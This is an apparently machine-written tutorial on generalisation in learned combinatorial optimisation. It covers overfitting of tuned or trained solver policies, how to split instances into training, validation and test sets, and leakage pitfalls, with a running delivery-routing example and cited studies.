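# Generalisation of learned optimisation policies: overfitting to training instances, and the use of validation and test sets

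## Learning an optimisation policy from a finite set of instances

Combinatorial optimisation is the search for the best option among too many to list, such as the shortest route through forty addresses or an assignment of true and false that satisfies a long logical formula. A specific problem of this kind, with all its data specified, is an *instance*. Many of these problems are NP-hard, which means that researchers think it unlikely that any method solves every instance in a time that grows only moderately with its size. Software still solves some instances with millions of variables, partly by using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work. People chose these rules and set their parameters mostly by trying them on examples.

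Over the last two decades, researchers have automated much of this trial and error. A program runs a method on a set of example instances, measures the result, changes the method and keeps the changes that improve the result. The outcome may be a list of parameter values, a neural network or a piece of code. Each of these defines a *policy*, a rule that is fixed before a new instance arrives and either solves the instance or makes decisions inside a solver. The difficulty is that the program learns from a finite set of past instances, while people want to use the policy on new ones.

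Bengio, Lodi and Prouvost (2018), in *Machine Learning for Combinatorial Optimization*, describe a delivery company in Montreal that must solve a travelling salesman problem (find the shortest tour through a set of points) every day. Most of its customers are downtown, a few are on Mont Royal, and the streets are more grid-like than in Paris but less so than in Phoenix. The company only needs short tours for its own problems. Nobody there could describe exactly what these problems have in common, but the company has a file of past ones.

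### Three settings

Solvers often have dozens of parameters, and *algorithm configuration* is the search for one setting of them that performs well across a set of instances. CPLEX, a commercial solver for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, had about 80 parameters affecting its search when Hutter, Hoos and colleagues (2014) tuned it with *ParamILS*, a program that automates what an engineer would do by hand. The program starts from some setting, changes one parameter, keeps the change if the average running time on the training instances falls, and stops when no single change helps. It then makes a random jump, repeats the search, and decides whether to keep the new setting or return to the old one. Hutter and colleagues split each of five collections of CPLEX problems in half, tuned on one half and tested on the other. On four of the five, the tuned settings were on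 average between 2 and 23 times faster than the defaults, which the vendor had itself worked hard to get right. Schede, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration*, report that in the best case, tuning cut the mean running time of SPEAR, a solver for logical formulas, from 787.1 seconds to 1.5 on software verification problems.

The search can extend beyond parameters to a solver's whole source code. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite satisfiability solvers (programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true). The models began with five entrants to the 2024 SAT Competition, and for about 70 rounds the only feedback came from that year's instances. Yu and colleagues then ran the evolved solvers on the 2025 competition's instances. Three of them solved 347,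 345 and 344 instances, against 334 for the human-designed 2025 winner on the same machines. The evolved solvers also came out ahead on the 2024 instances, but those had guided the search, so the 2025 results are better evidence of generalisation.

Another approach keeps the solver's framework and trains a policy to make one kind of decision inside it. Exact solvers for mixed-integer linear programs (linear objective, linear constraints, some variables restricted to whole numbers) use branch and bound. The solver drops the whole-number requirement and solves the much easier problem that remains. If a variable comes out fractional, say 3.4 vans, the solver splits the problem into one with at most 3 vans and one with at least 4, and treats each in the same way. It discards any subproblem whose easy version is no better than the best whole-number solution so far. Usually several variables are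 fractional at once, and the choice among them can greatly change the size of the search tree. One good rule, strong branching, tests many candidates before each split and picks the one that improves the bound most. Because strong branching is slow, researchers record its choices on training instances and fit a fast model to imitate them. A bad imitation slows the solver but cannot make the answer wrong, because splitting on any fractional variable is valid.

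Other policies build solutions themselves. The nearest-neighbour heuristic for the travelling salesman problem always goes to the closest unvisited city. Bengio and colleagues describe how Elias Khalil and co-workers replaced distance with a score that a neural network learned by trial and error, with the length of the partial tour as its reward. In *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics*, Min and Gomes (2026) use a network that outputs a complete tour in one pass instead of building it step by step. It beats nearest-neighbour baselines on problems of 100, 200 and 500 cities, but those baselines are weak. Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) write in *The XL Instances for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem* that only very recently have some learned methods, often hybrids, caught up with the best classical ones on standard routing problems.

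*Algorithm selection* starts from a fixed collection of existing methods, the *portfolio*, and learns to predict which will do best on an instance from its measurable features, such as the number of variables and clauses in a formula. Selection helps only if different methods do best on different instances, and the time spent computing the features counts towards the total running time. Schede and colleagues treat selection as a special case of configuration in which the only parameter is the name of the algorithm, and its value may differ from one instance to the next.

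### The objective

One formulation, which Bengio and colleagues set out, covers all of this. Let $I$ be the set of possible instances and $P$ a probability distribution over them, which reflects how likely each one is to turn up. Let $A$ be the set of methods that the search could return, and $m(i,a)$ the cost of method $a$ on instance $i$, where lower is better. The aim is

$$\min_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P} \; m(i,a).$$

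The aim is to minimise the *expected cost*, which is the average cost over all the instances the method might be run on, weighted by how often each will occur. The settings differ only in what $A$ contains. In configuration, $A$ is the set of parameter settings. For a neural branching rule with weights $\theta$, every value of $\theta$ gives a different solver, so $A$ is a continuous space with perhaps millions of dimensions. In algorithm selection, $A$ is the set of all rules that map an instance's features to a member of the portfolio. The cost $m$ can be running time, the number of nodes in the search tree or the length of a route.

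Nobody can compute the expectation, because nobody knows $P$. The Montreal company cannot even describe it. So the search minimises an average over a finite training set $D_{\text{train}}$ of instances from $P$ instead:

$$\min_{a \in A} \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{train}}|} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{train}}} m(i,a).$$

This average is the *training cost*, or *empirical risk*, and choosing the method that minimises it is *empirical risk minimisation*. Every problem in the sections that follow comes from replacing the first formula with the second. The replacement also assumes that the training instances are independent draws from the same distribution, which *On Performance Estimation in Automatic Algorithm Configuration* (2019) makes explicit for solver tuning. Real records often satisfy this assumption only roughly, because deliveries on two consecutive days, for example, have a lot in common.

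The formulas so far treat the cost of a method on an instance as one fixed number, which is rarely true. Running times vary with the hardware, parallel computations finish in different orders, and many solvers make random choices that depend on a seed, the number that starts their random number generator. Bengio and colleagues collect all of this in a variable $\tau$ and average over it too. With $\pi$ for the policy and $a(\pi,\tau)$ for the solver that results, the goal becomes

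$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau} \; m\big(i, a(\pi,\tau)\big).$$

The inner average is over repeated attempts at one instance, and the outer average is over instances. In practice, an evaluation is a list of runs, each pairing an instance with a seed. Hutter and colleagues hide both the test instances and the test seeds from their tuning program, because a parameter setting can also do well by chance on particular seeds.

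A branching rule that imitates strong branching is trained to minimise its disagreement with the expert, without using $m$. Low disagreement therefore does not guarantee good performance on $m$. A rule that often picks a different variable may still produce small trees if several variables were about equally good, while a rule with high agreement may choose badly in the few places where the choice matters. The training cost of such a policy is still the average of $m$ over the training instances, which has to be measured by running the solver.

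### The generalisation gap and the three sets

The *generalisation gap* is the expected cost of a method minus its training cost. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, point out that this makes the following identity a tautology, though a useful one:

expected cost = training cost + generalisation gap.

Suppose a routing policy produces routes that are 2% too long on the training days and would average 5% too long over all the days the company might face. The generalisation gap is then 3 percentage points. Training can reduce the excess length on the training days, and the designer can measure that reduction as it happens, but can estimate the gap only by testing the policy on instances it did not learn from.

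For a method fixed before looking at the training set, the gap is zero on average, because the training instances are a fair sample of its cost. Choosing a method by its training cost creates the bias. Let $\hat a$ be the method with the lowest training cost and $a^*$ the one with the lowest expected cost. The training cost of $\hat a$ is at most that of $a^*$, because the search picked the minimum. Averaged over all possible training sets, the training cost of $a^*$ equals its expected cost, because $a^*$ does not depend on the sample. The expected cost of $a^*$ is at most that of $\hat a$, by definition. On average, the training cost of $\hat a$ is therefore at most its expected cost. The same argument applies without neural networks, for example when an engineer tries ten settings by hand and keeps the best.

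*Overfitting* means lowering the training cost in ways that do not lower the expected cost, or that raise it. A positive gap between the two costs does not by itself show overfitting, because both can fall while the gap widens, in which case training is still helping. In solver tuning, overfitting is usually called over-tuning, and *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) identifies over-tuning to the training instances as its most common form. When Hutter and colleagues judged each parameter setting by a single run, the tuning program was fast, but on one satisfiability benchmark it chose a configuration that did worse on new instances than the solver's default. A policy flexible enough to memorise its training instances can overfit even more severely.

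The standard defence is to divide the available instances into separate sets and let each serve one purpose.

The *training set* is used to fit the methods, which means setting the weights of a network, the values of the parameters or the text of a program. This stage normally produces several *candidates*, each a fully specified method. They may differ in network size, amount of training or random start.

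The *validation set* is used to choose which candidate to keep. The candidates have not learned from these instances, so their scores here are a fairer basis for comparison than their scores on the training instances. *UniHetCO* (2026), for example, trains a neural solver for several types of graph problem. After every five passes over the training data, it scores the current network on validation instances against optimal values from the commercial solver Gurobi. It keeps the best version and stops training when the score has not improved for three consecutive checks.

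The *test set* provides an estimate of the expected cost of the candidate already chosen, which helps in deciding whether to use it at all. The validation score is unsuitable for this because the chosen candidate scored best partly through good luck on the validation instances. Choosing a candidate by its test score would bias that score in the same way, and Bengio and colleagues call this a form of data dredging.

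In practice, algorithm configuration commonly uses only a training set and a test set, and selects the configuration that performs best on the training set. Work on heuristics written by language models often does the same. *EPOCH* (2026), for example, searches using 64 training instances, selects the heuristic with the best training score, and only then evaluates it on held-out instances. The test estimate remains unbiased, but there is no safeguard against selecting an overfitted candidate. Some authors swap the terms "validation" and "test", so it is worth checking which set a paper used for selection.

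### Why only unseen instances count

Measuring the training cost already requires solving the training instances, usually many times, so nobody needs a policy for them afterwards. The Montreal company could store the best tour it ever found for each past day in a table, which would have a perfect training cost but be useless for a new day. As Bengio and colleagues write, "learning without generalization is pointless!" Long training can be worthwhile because the policy will be used on future instances. Hutter and colleagues gave each tuning run on CPLEX two days of processor time, which would be absurd for a handful of problems but is reasonable if the solver then runs faster for years.

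Generalisation does not matter when the training instances are the only ones that need solving. A planner who has to lay out one factory, once, needs a good solution only to that instance, so any amount of specialisation is welcome. CVRPLib, an online library of vehicle routing problems, ran a contest of this kind from 12 January to 11 February 2026. Teams had 30 days and unlimited computing power to find the shortest routes they could for 100 fixed instances, and they scored points for as long as their solution remained the best known. How well a team's method worked on other instances did not affect its score.

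Even so, generalisation still matters to some extent. The CVRPLib organisers kept the official instances secret until the start, but months earlier they had published a program that generates statistically similar ones, so any team that tuned its method in advance needed the tuning to carry over to the official instances. Learning can also take place within a single run. In one branching method that Bengio and colleagues describe, the solver uses strong branching at the top of the search tree, fits a model to those choices, and uses the model further down, where the subproblems differ from those it was fitted to. The time spent learning then counts as solving time. Showing that such a procedure beats another still requires comparing them on new instances, because its developers adjusted it by trial and error on the old ones.

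### The delivery company's 1,000 days

From here on, one invented example illustrates each stage of the work. A delivery company has records of 1,000 days. Each day is one instance, consisting of a depot and that day's customer addresses. The company wants a policy that quickly produces a short route each morning.

The cost of a policy on a given day is the *excess length*, the percentage by which its route exceeds the best known route for that day:

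$$m(i,a) = 100 \times \frac{L(i,a) - L_{\text{best}}(i)}{L_{\text{best}}(i)},$$

where $L(i,a)$ is the length of the policy's route and $L_{\text{best}}(i)$ that of the best known one. If the best known route is 180 km and the policy's is 189 km, the cost is 5%. Averaging the percentages gives a quiet Tuesday the same weight as the last delivery day before Christmas. A company that cared only about total kilometres might prefer to add up the lengths first.

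A policy's measured excess depends on the quality of the best known routes used as the reference. Queiroga and colleagues complain that many early papers on learned routing measured their methods against inferior routes, which made the errors look small. If the reference is itself 4% longer than the optimum, a policy that is 5% too long shows an excess of only about 1%. Best known lengths can also improve over time. For one CVRPLib instance with more than 6,000 customers, the best known length was 1,530,010 when the contest opened in January 2026, and CVRPLib (2026) posted an improvement to 1,527,114 in November. A method that matched the January record had zero excess then and has about 0.19% now. The delivery company's days have far fewer customers, and strong conventional solvers get very close to the optimum at that scale. The company therefore runs one such solver for a long time on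 each of the 1,000 days, stores the results, and measures every candidate against them. It can do this for the validation and test days too, provided that the training program has no access to those routes.

*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge Data Set* documents a large public collection based on actual delivery routes in US cities. In ORTEC's *EURO Meets NeurIPS 2022 Vehicle Routing Competition*, the organisers supplied 250 instances from an American grocery delivery service and determined the final results on hidden test instances.

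The company splits its days by date, because the policy, once in use, will only face days later than the ones it learned from. Days 1 to 600 are the training set, days 601 to 800 the validation set and days 801 to 1,000 the test set. The engineers will fit candidate policies on the training set and compare them on the validation set. They won't run any candidate on the test set until they have chosen one.

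## Defining the target distribution and splitting the instances

Before the delivery company splits its 1,000 days, it has to decide which future days the policy is for, because a test day should be new in the same ways as the days on which the policy will run. If the company will keep delivering in one city, the distribution $P$ covers later days in that city. If it plans to open a depot elsewhere or sell the policy to other carriers, $P$ is wider, and the 1,000 days may be a poor sample of it.

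### How broad to make the distribution

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Montreal company for which a policy that works only in Montreal is already worth money. At the other extreme, a firm that sells a MILP solver wants a branching rule that works on whatever its clients bring, which could be almost any real MILP. If the Montreal company expanded, it would have to choose between one policy per city, one per continent and one for everything. Bengio and colleagues favour a distribution small enough for the policy to exploit its structure, though they thought the field too young to say how small.

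A simple inequality supports the narrow choice. Suppose a share $w$ of the company's future days fall in its old city and the rest in a new one, and let $C_1(a)$ and $C_2(a)$ be the expected costs of policy $a$ in the two cities. Then

$$\min_a \big[ w\,C_1(a) + (1-w)\,C_2(a) \big] \;\ge\; w \min_a C_1(a) + (1-w) \min_a C_2(a).$$

The left side is the best that one policy can do over both cities, and the right side is what two policies achieve when each is the best for its own city. A single policy can at most match the two, by recognising which city it is in. But the inequality assumes that the company can find these best policies, and with finite data it can't. If the new city has 50 recorded days, a policy trained on those alone will probably overfit, whereas one trained on 650 days from both cities can use whatever the cities have in common. The company must also train, maintain and deploy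 each extra policy.

For MILPs, the evidence so far favours narrow distributions. *A Distance Metric for Mixed Integer Programming Instances* (Maudet and Danoy, 2025) reviews learned solver components and concludes that they have worked only within restricted sets of similar instances, usually one problem type at various sizes. MIPLIB, the standard public library of MILPs, is far more mixed. *Beyond Local Selection* (2025) studies learned cutting-plane selection, the choice of extra constraints that tighten the problem's relaxation. It describes learning over the whole library as extremely hard, and uses 40 MIPLIB instances that resemble one another, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. A good score on the eight test instances supports a claim about MILPs like those 40, but not about MIPLIB as a whole.

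Solver tuning has the same limit. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* recommends tuning mainly on homogeneous sets, where settings that do well on some instances tend to do well on the others. On a mixed set, tuning can return a setting worse than the default, and an algorithm portfolio is a better choice.

The definition of the target distribution should also cover how difficult the instances are. Instances that no setting solves within the time limit give a tuning program no useful information, so there is a case for removing them from the training set, although this biases the set towards easy instances. Removing them from the test set is harder to defend if the solver will be used on such instances. Test instances can also be harder than the training instances, as in a benchmark for the satisfiability solver Lingeling whose designers trained on the easier instances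 and kept the hard ones for testing. *Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (2026) drew 60 MIPLIB instances at random and dropped one because the solver could not finish preprocessing it in 600 seconds. Dropping one instance in 60 hardly matters, but on a harder collection the same rule would remove the cases that a user most wants help with.

### Recorded, benchmark and synthetic instances

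Recorded instances come from the application itself, so they contain patterns that nobody could specify by hand. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora et al., 2022) describes 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 in Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. Amazon supplied 6,112 of them for training and kept 3,072 for evaluation. The training routes are labelled as low, medium or high quality, while the evaluation routes are all high quality. This suited the contest, which asked for stop sequences like those of experienced drivers. A company that wants short routes every day shouldn't restrict its evaluation set in this way. The labels depend partly on delivery defects and productivity, so the restriction would exclude many of the days that went badly.

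Public, widely studied benchmark instances make it easy to compare methods. Accorsi, Lodi and Vigo (2021), in *Guidelines for the Computational Testing of Machine Learning approaches*, urge researchers on learned routing to use them, because the difficulty of a routing instance depends heavily on the locations of the customers and the depot, the vehicle capacity and the spread of demands. However, a benchmark need not be a random sample of anything. The curators of MIPLIB 2017 selected for variety, keeping 1,065 of 5,721 submissions and marking 240 of those for evaluating solvers. An average over the 240 therefore weights problem types as the curators did, and a user who solves only scheduling problems has little reason to use those weights.

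*RP-DQN* (2021), a study of learned vehicle routing, uses a program to generate synthetic instances. The program places 20, 50 or 100 customers uniformly at random in a square and gives each a demand from 1 to 9. Because it can generate unlimited instances, training uses each one only once, and the test set holds 10,000 new instances of each size from the same distribution. The training and test instances are therefore independent, and the policy has little chance to memorise any single training instance. The test score is an excellent estimate of the policy's cost on uniformly random customers, but customers in real cities are not distributed this way.

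A better generator varies the features that matter. *Genetic Programming with Behaviour-based Niching for Learning Guided Local Search* (2026) crosses three patterns of customer positions, six distributions of demand and five typical route sizes, and trains on one instance of each of the 90 combinations. A second set of 90 new instances, drawn from the same combinations, is used to monitor the search. This covers a wider range than one recipe does, but weighting the combinations equally is again the designers' choice.

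The delivery company could use more than one source, for example by training on both the real days and artificial days generated from the addresses in its records. In that case, it should split the records before building the generator. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of credit-default data, requires that the generator use only training records and that generated records never enter the held-out data. If the company built its generator from all 1,000 days, an address that first appeared on day 900 could turn up in training.

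### What to split

Because the policy will run on new instances, all data from one instance should stay in the same set. A learned branching rule trains on search states, each a subproblem together with the choice that strong branching made there, and one MILP can yield thousands of them. A subproblem differs from its parent in the tree by only one variable bound. If a random fifth of the states is held out, nearly every held-out state has a very similar state in the training set, and the model's accuracy mainly shows that it can interpolate within trees it has already seen. *On Statistical Learning of Branch and Bound for Vehicle Routing Optimization* (2023) avoids this by collecting strong-branching decisions from six routing instances and evaluating on eight others.

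Repeated runs of one instance under different random seeds also have to go in the same set, as do repeated measurements of its features. If the delivery company's policy builds a route stop by stop, a day with 120 stops gives 120 decisions, which all belong in the same set. At 120 stops a day, 600 training days give 72,000 decisions, but the sample size is still 600, and how well the policy generalises to new days depends on that number.

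Some instances are so closely related that they belong in the same split, and the simplest case is an exact copy. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) audits the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 datasets for classifying time series. In 17 of the datasets, at least one test series is identical to a training series, and in one of these, 67 of the 180 test series are. In another 24, training and test series share a source, such as the same person. Near copies also do harm. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that image models memorise near-identical pictures as well as identical ones. In optimisation, copies can be harder to spot. Reordering the customers in a routing instance or the constraints in a MILP gives the same instance, and rotating a map by 90 degrees leaves the optimal tour unchanged.

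Training and test instances can also be related on purpose. *Learning-Enhanced Neighborhood Selection for the Vehicle Routing Problem with Time Windows* (2024) tests on ten instances with 1,000 customers each, which share the same customer locations and differ only in the time windows, the hours in which customers accept deliveries. The 100 training instances were generated from the test instances, ten from each, and keep the same locations. This is a fair test for a firm that serves the same 1,000 addresses every day while the hours change, but it does not show how the policy would perform with other customer locations.

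The target determines how to split families of instances. If the method must work on problem types or generators not seen in training, all instances of one type, or from one generator, should be on the same side of the split. If the target is the output of one fixed generator, as in *RP-DQN*, independent draws can go on both sides. The delivery company's target is a single city, so the same streets may appear in training and test. To get evidence about a new city, it would have to hold out a whole city, which it can't do with records from only one. With Amazon's data, a method could be trained on four metropolitan areas and tested on the fifth, with each area held out in turn, though five results would give only a rough estimate for a sixth area.

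Dated records bring in one more kind of relative, the neighbouring day. A random split of the 1,000 days would put most test days between two training days, with many of the same customers, the same roadworks and the same weather. The evidence on how much this matters comes from prediction tasks, where researchers have measured it directly:

- *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compares random and chronological splits on records from one ship. Under random splits, training and test performance stayed close for all six models. Under the chronological split they diverged sharply for the models built from ensembles of decision trees.
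- *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) concerns the prediction of clicks on advertisements. A random split raised AUC (the chance that a model ranks a clicked item above an unclicked one) by about 0.014 over a test on the next day. From a second starting date, the difference was below 0.001.
- *TabReD* (2024) compares the two kinds of split on several industrial datasets, one of them on delivery times, and the ranking of the types of model changed with the split.

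A random split can therefore inflate the test score a lot or not at all, and the only way to find out is to try the chronological split. The company's division by date already respects the order, but its 200 test days cover less than seven months even if the company delivers every day, so they may include no December. The test days also lie between 201 and 400 days after the last training day, so the test score may be too pessimistic if the company plans to refit its policy every month. Parcels that the driver could not deliver on day 600 may also reappear on day 601, but dropping a few days at each boundary removes that link and loses little data.

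### Leave-instance-out and leave-problem-out

The effect of splitting up related instances has been unusually easy to see in algorithm selection. Petelin and Cenikj (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, examined continuous black-box optimisation, where a method searches for a function's lowest point using only the function's values at points it chooses. The usual benchmark, COCO, has 24 problem classes, each consisting of shifted or otherwise transformed versions of one function. They took the first 15 instances of each class in five dimensions, 360 in all, and ran five optimisers on them: a genetic algorithm, differential evolution, particle swarm optimisation, an evolution strategy and CMA-ES. Each optimiser ran 30 times per instance, with 5,000 function evaluations per run. The quantity to predict was each optimiser's average rank on an instance.

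They then compared five ways of predicting the ranking. One ordered the optimisers at random. Another always predicted their average ranks on the training set, and so always recommended the same optimiser. The other three were random forests (averages of many decision trees) with different inputs. The first forest received 85 standard landscape features, which are statistics that describe a function's shape from a sample of its points. The second received 85 features that Petelin and Cenikj had designed to be useless for selection. To compute each of these, they multiplied the sampled function values by an arbitrary constant, applied an arbitrary function such as a sine or a square root, and took a mean or a quantile, ignoring where the points lay. The third received only the name of the class.

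The score is the *pairwise ranking error*, the share of optimiser pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order. Five optimisers make ten pairs, so an error of 0.1 means that one pair is in the wrong order on a typical instance. *Leave-instance-out* splits the instances of each class between the training and test sets. *Leave-problem-out* uses one whole class as the test set and the other 23 as the training set.

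| Prediction based on | Error, leave-instance-out | Leave-problem-out |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | about 0.5 | worst |
| Average ranks | about 0.3 | about the same as the three below |
| Deliberately uninformative features | about 0.13 | about the same |
| Landscape features | about 0.10 | about the same |
| Class label alone | 0.05 | about the same |

The class label performed best in the first test because the optimisers behave similarly on all instances of a class. If a new instance is labelled as class 7, a model can reuse the ranking from the training instances of class 7. Any input that identifies the class allows this, and even the arbitrary statistics of function values identify it fairly well. When the test class is absent from training, the model has no ranking to reuse, so the label and the arbitrary statistics lose their advantage. The landscape features also lost theirs,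 which suggests that most of their gain under leave-instance-out came from recognising classes too.

Landscape features may still be useful. Petelin and Cenikj say that COCO's classes are too few and too unlike each other to be a good test of leave-problem-out, and a model can hardly learn what makes a function suit CMA-ES from 23 unrelated examples. They also warn that scoring no better than their useless feature set does not prove that a feature set is useless. They do reject the idea that leave-instance-out is an easier step towards leave-problem-out, since a model can improve on leave-instance-out by getting better at recognising classes.

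*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) reports a further weakness, which is that a model's predictions can get worse after a change that leaves the correct answers the same. Some optimisers, including CMA-ES, use only the order of the function values, so stretching the values unevenly while preserving their order does not change their search. Tanaka and colleagues trained a model on 100 instances of each COCO function, in ten dimensions, to predict which of two such optimisers would win. On ten other instances of each function its R² was 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the mean. After they stretched the test functions, it fell to 0.23. A model that used only features unaffected by stretching scored 0.45 with or without stretching. When they left whole functions out of training and tested on those, the median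 R² was −0.16 or lower in every condition they tried. These results come from one benchmark, and the comparison between the two models became inconclusive when they also allowed for chance in which functions the benchmark contains.

Leave-instance-out is still the right test when future instances will be new versions of known classes. *On the Influence of the Feature Computation Budget on Per-Instance Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses it for that reason, since it studies how much computation to spend on features, not generalisation beyond the training distribution. Petelin and Cenikj ask anyone who uses it to show why the problem set justifies it. The delivery company can do so, because its class is the city and tomorrow's instance is a new day in the same city. Average ranks are too weak a baseline for this test, and the appropriate one is a table with one recommendation per class. In Petelin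 and Cenikj's experiment, the landscape features made twice as many errors as the class label. If the user knows the class of every new instance, the table is simpler and better. Where the target is uncertain, researchers can report both scores, as *Geometric Probing for Algorithm Selection in Continuous Black-Box Optimization* (2026) does.

### A sound split with a misleading measure

Petelin and Cenikj's second finding is that leave-problem-out does not protect against a badly chosen measure. Many selection studies train a model to predict *target precision*, the difference between the best value an optimiser found and the true minimum. This difference depends on the function's scale, which varies greatly across COCO's functions. Multiplying a function by 1,000 makes every optimiser's precision a thousand times larger but usually leaves the optimisers' ranking unchanged.

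Petelin and Cenikj trained a random forest to predict precision from one feature, the difference between the largest and smallest sampled function values. Under leave-problem-out evaluation, its mean squared error was an order of magnitude below that of a baseline that always predicted the average precision. The advantage disappeared when they converted the predicted precisions into rankings of the five optimisers. Four models, two that predicted precision and two that predicted ranks, showed no significant difference in pairwise ranking error. The forest had learned that functions with a large range of values produce large errors, which is true of all five optimisers and so does not help in choosing one.

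The delivery company would have the same problem if it measured excess length in kilometres. A policy whose routes are 2% too long adds 1.2 km on a 60 km day and 3.6 km on a 180 km day. A model given only the number of stops could then predict every policy's excess quite well without helping the company choose between policies. Measuring the excess as a percentage removes most of this effect. The company should also judge a selector by the length of the routes that its chosen policies produce.

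### Checking a split

Most of the errors above are detectable before training starts, from the instances and their records alone.

1. Write one sentence that says what will be new about future instances: a new day, a new city, a new problem type. For the company it reads "later days, same city, same depot".

2. Give every instance labels for whatever could link it to another: its date, its source, its generator, the instance someone modified to make it, and its problem type. Labels whose values will be new in use must not have the same value on both sides of the split. In the company's case this applies to the date only.

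3. Split before doing anything that looks at the data, including fitting a generator, choosing features and computing the averages used to rescale them.

4. Look for exact copies. Put each instance into a standard form first, for example by sorting the customers and rounding the coordinates, and then compare. *PaMIR* includes this step because the same record can look different when one file stores a number as an integer and another stores it as a decimal.

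5. Look for near copies, by finding the closest training instance to each test instance and reading through the closest pairs. Labels alone can miss them: *bioLeak* (2026) reports thousands of near-identical pairs in pooled medical data, probably including the same patients in different studies, so holding out whole studies did not guarantee independence. For MILPs, Maudet and Danoy's distance compares the mix of variable types, coefficients and constraints. It ignores size by design, which makes it good at finding instances of the same problem type and poor at telling a copy from a cousin.

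6. Decide what to do with the copies. If they come from the way someone assembled the collection, remove them from the training set, as *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* advises, because removing them from the test set changes the distribution it represents. If they reflect repetition that will continue in use, such as a Tuesday round with the same 30 shops every week, keep them. A split by date preserves the natural rate of repetition.

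7. Run a baseline that can only recognise instances, such as a table with one answer per class or a rule that copies the answer from the most similar training instance. If it does about as well as the learned policy, the score is no evidence that the policy has learned more than recognition.

8. Within the training and validation instances, fit the same method under a random split and under the intended one, and compare the two scores. The difference estimates how much the method gains from related instances. The test set has to stay out of this comparison.

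9. Report how many independent groups each set contains as well as how many instances. The company's training set has 72,000 decisions, 600 days and one city.

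## How a policy overfits its training instances, and what reduces it

The delivery company has stored the best known route for each of its 600 training days, so its engineers could quickly build a policy that looks up each list of addresses in a table. If the list belongs to a training day, the policy returns the stored route. Otherwise it uses the nearest-neighbour rule, which in this example gives routes 25% too long.

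This policy's excess length on the 600 training days is exactly 0%, because the excess is measured against the same routes that the table stores. The list on day 601 matches no row in the table, and the excess rises to 25%, so the generalisation gap is 25 percentage points. If a rival policy had learned something about the city and its routes were 3% too long on every day, old or new, empirical risk minimisation would still choose the table, since 0 is less than 3. Further checking on the 600 days would not reverse the choice, because the table really is better on those days.

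A policy can memorise routes only if it has room to store them. A route through 120 stops is one of 120! possible orders, which takes about 660 bits to record, so 600 routes take about 400,000 bits, or 50 kilobytes. A neural network with 64,000 weights of 32 bits each can hold about five times that much. A formula with ten such coefficients has 320 bits, too few to store a single route. If the formula does well on 600 different days, it must be using something that the days have in common. Program code falls in between, because a program can include a table of routes in its text.

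Real policies usually overfit by learning coincidences in the training instances, and seldom by storing whole routes. For example, a network might learn to serve the harbour before the station because that order was shorter on the nine training days with customers in both. If the order was shorter only because of the other customers on those days, learning it shortens the training routes but doesn't help on new days such as day 601. Hundreds of these coincidences can add up to a large gap between training and test performance, and they are hard to find by inspecting the weights.

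### What a search can adapt to

A tuning or training program improves measured performance in any way its candidates allow, so it can adapt to anything that stays the same during training and changes afterwards. This includes much more than the instances.

A small training set is less reliable when the instances are of different kinds. Suppose 70% of the company's future days are city rounds and 30% are country rounds. Setting A's rounds are 2% too long in the city and 8% too long in the country, while setting B's are 4% and 5% too long. A is better over all future days, averaging 3.8% against B's 4.3%. But B has the lower average on any training set with more than 40% country rounds, which happens in about 15% of random sets of ten days and practically never in random sets of 600.

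Tuning with a fixed random seed also causes overfitting, even on a single instance. In *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter tuned Saps, a randomised satisfiability solver, on one formula, so that training and test runs differed only in their seeds. They used SMAC, a tuning program that chooses which settings to try with a statistical model of how well settings perform. They measured performance by the average number of search steps, which is exactly reproducible for a given seed. They gave SMAC 1, 10 or 100 fixed seeds, and in a fourth condition let SMAC handle the seeds itself, using more of them for the settings that looked best. They ran each condition ten times and tested the resulting settings on 1,000 other seeds.

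With one seed, SMAC quickly reached the lowest training cost, but its settings did badly on the new seeds. With 10 or 100 seeds, it improved more slowly but generalised better. SMAC with its own handling of seeds was fast and generalised best. Seeds are easy to vary because anyone can draw as many as they like, while instances are often scarce. Eggensperger and colleagues expect a setting that fails on new seeds to fail on new instances too. They also advise against letting the program tune the seed, which can make over-tuning worse.

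Overfitting also occurs because tuning programs save time by comparing a new setting with the current best on only some of the training instances. The program may replace the current best before testing the new setting on the rest, which can be a mistake if the early instances are unusual. Eggensperger and colleagues found an extreme case when they tuned the solver Clasp on LABS, a family of formulas about binary sequences that bear little resemblance to shifted copies of themselves. Tuning made performance worse even on the training set. Doubling the number of runs of SMAC, the tuning program, and giving each run five times the budget slightly improved performance on the training set but not on the test set. The results surprised them because all the formulas came from one family.

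The best setting can also depend on the computer used for tuning. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned three satisfiability solvers on the same type of formula, once on Amazon's cloud and once on a university cluster, with 12 SMAC runs per solver on each. They measured PAR10, the average running time with each run that hits the time limit counted as ten times the limit. On Amazon the best solver after tuning was Minisat-HACK-999ED, with 187 seconds against 215 for Clasp. On the cluster Clasp was best, with 193 against 205. The Minisat setting found on Amazon did worse on the cluster than both tuned rivals. The company should therefore tune on the type of machine that will run the policy each morning, or at least check a few settings on both.

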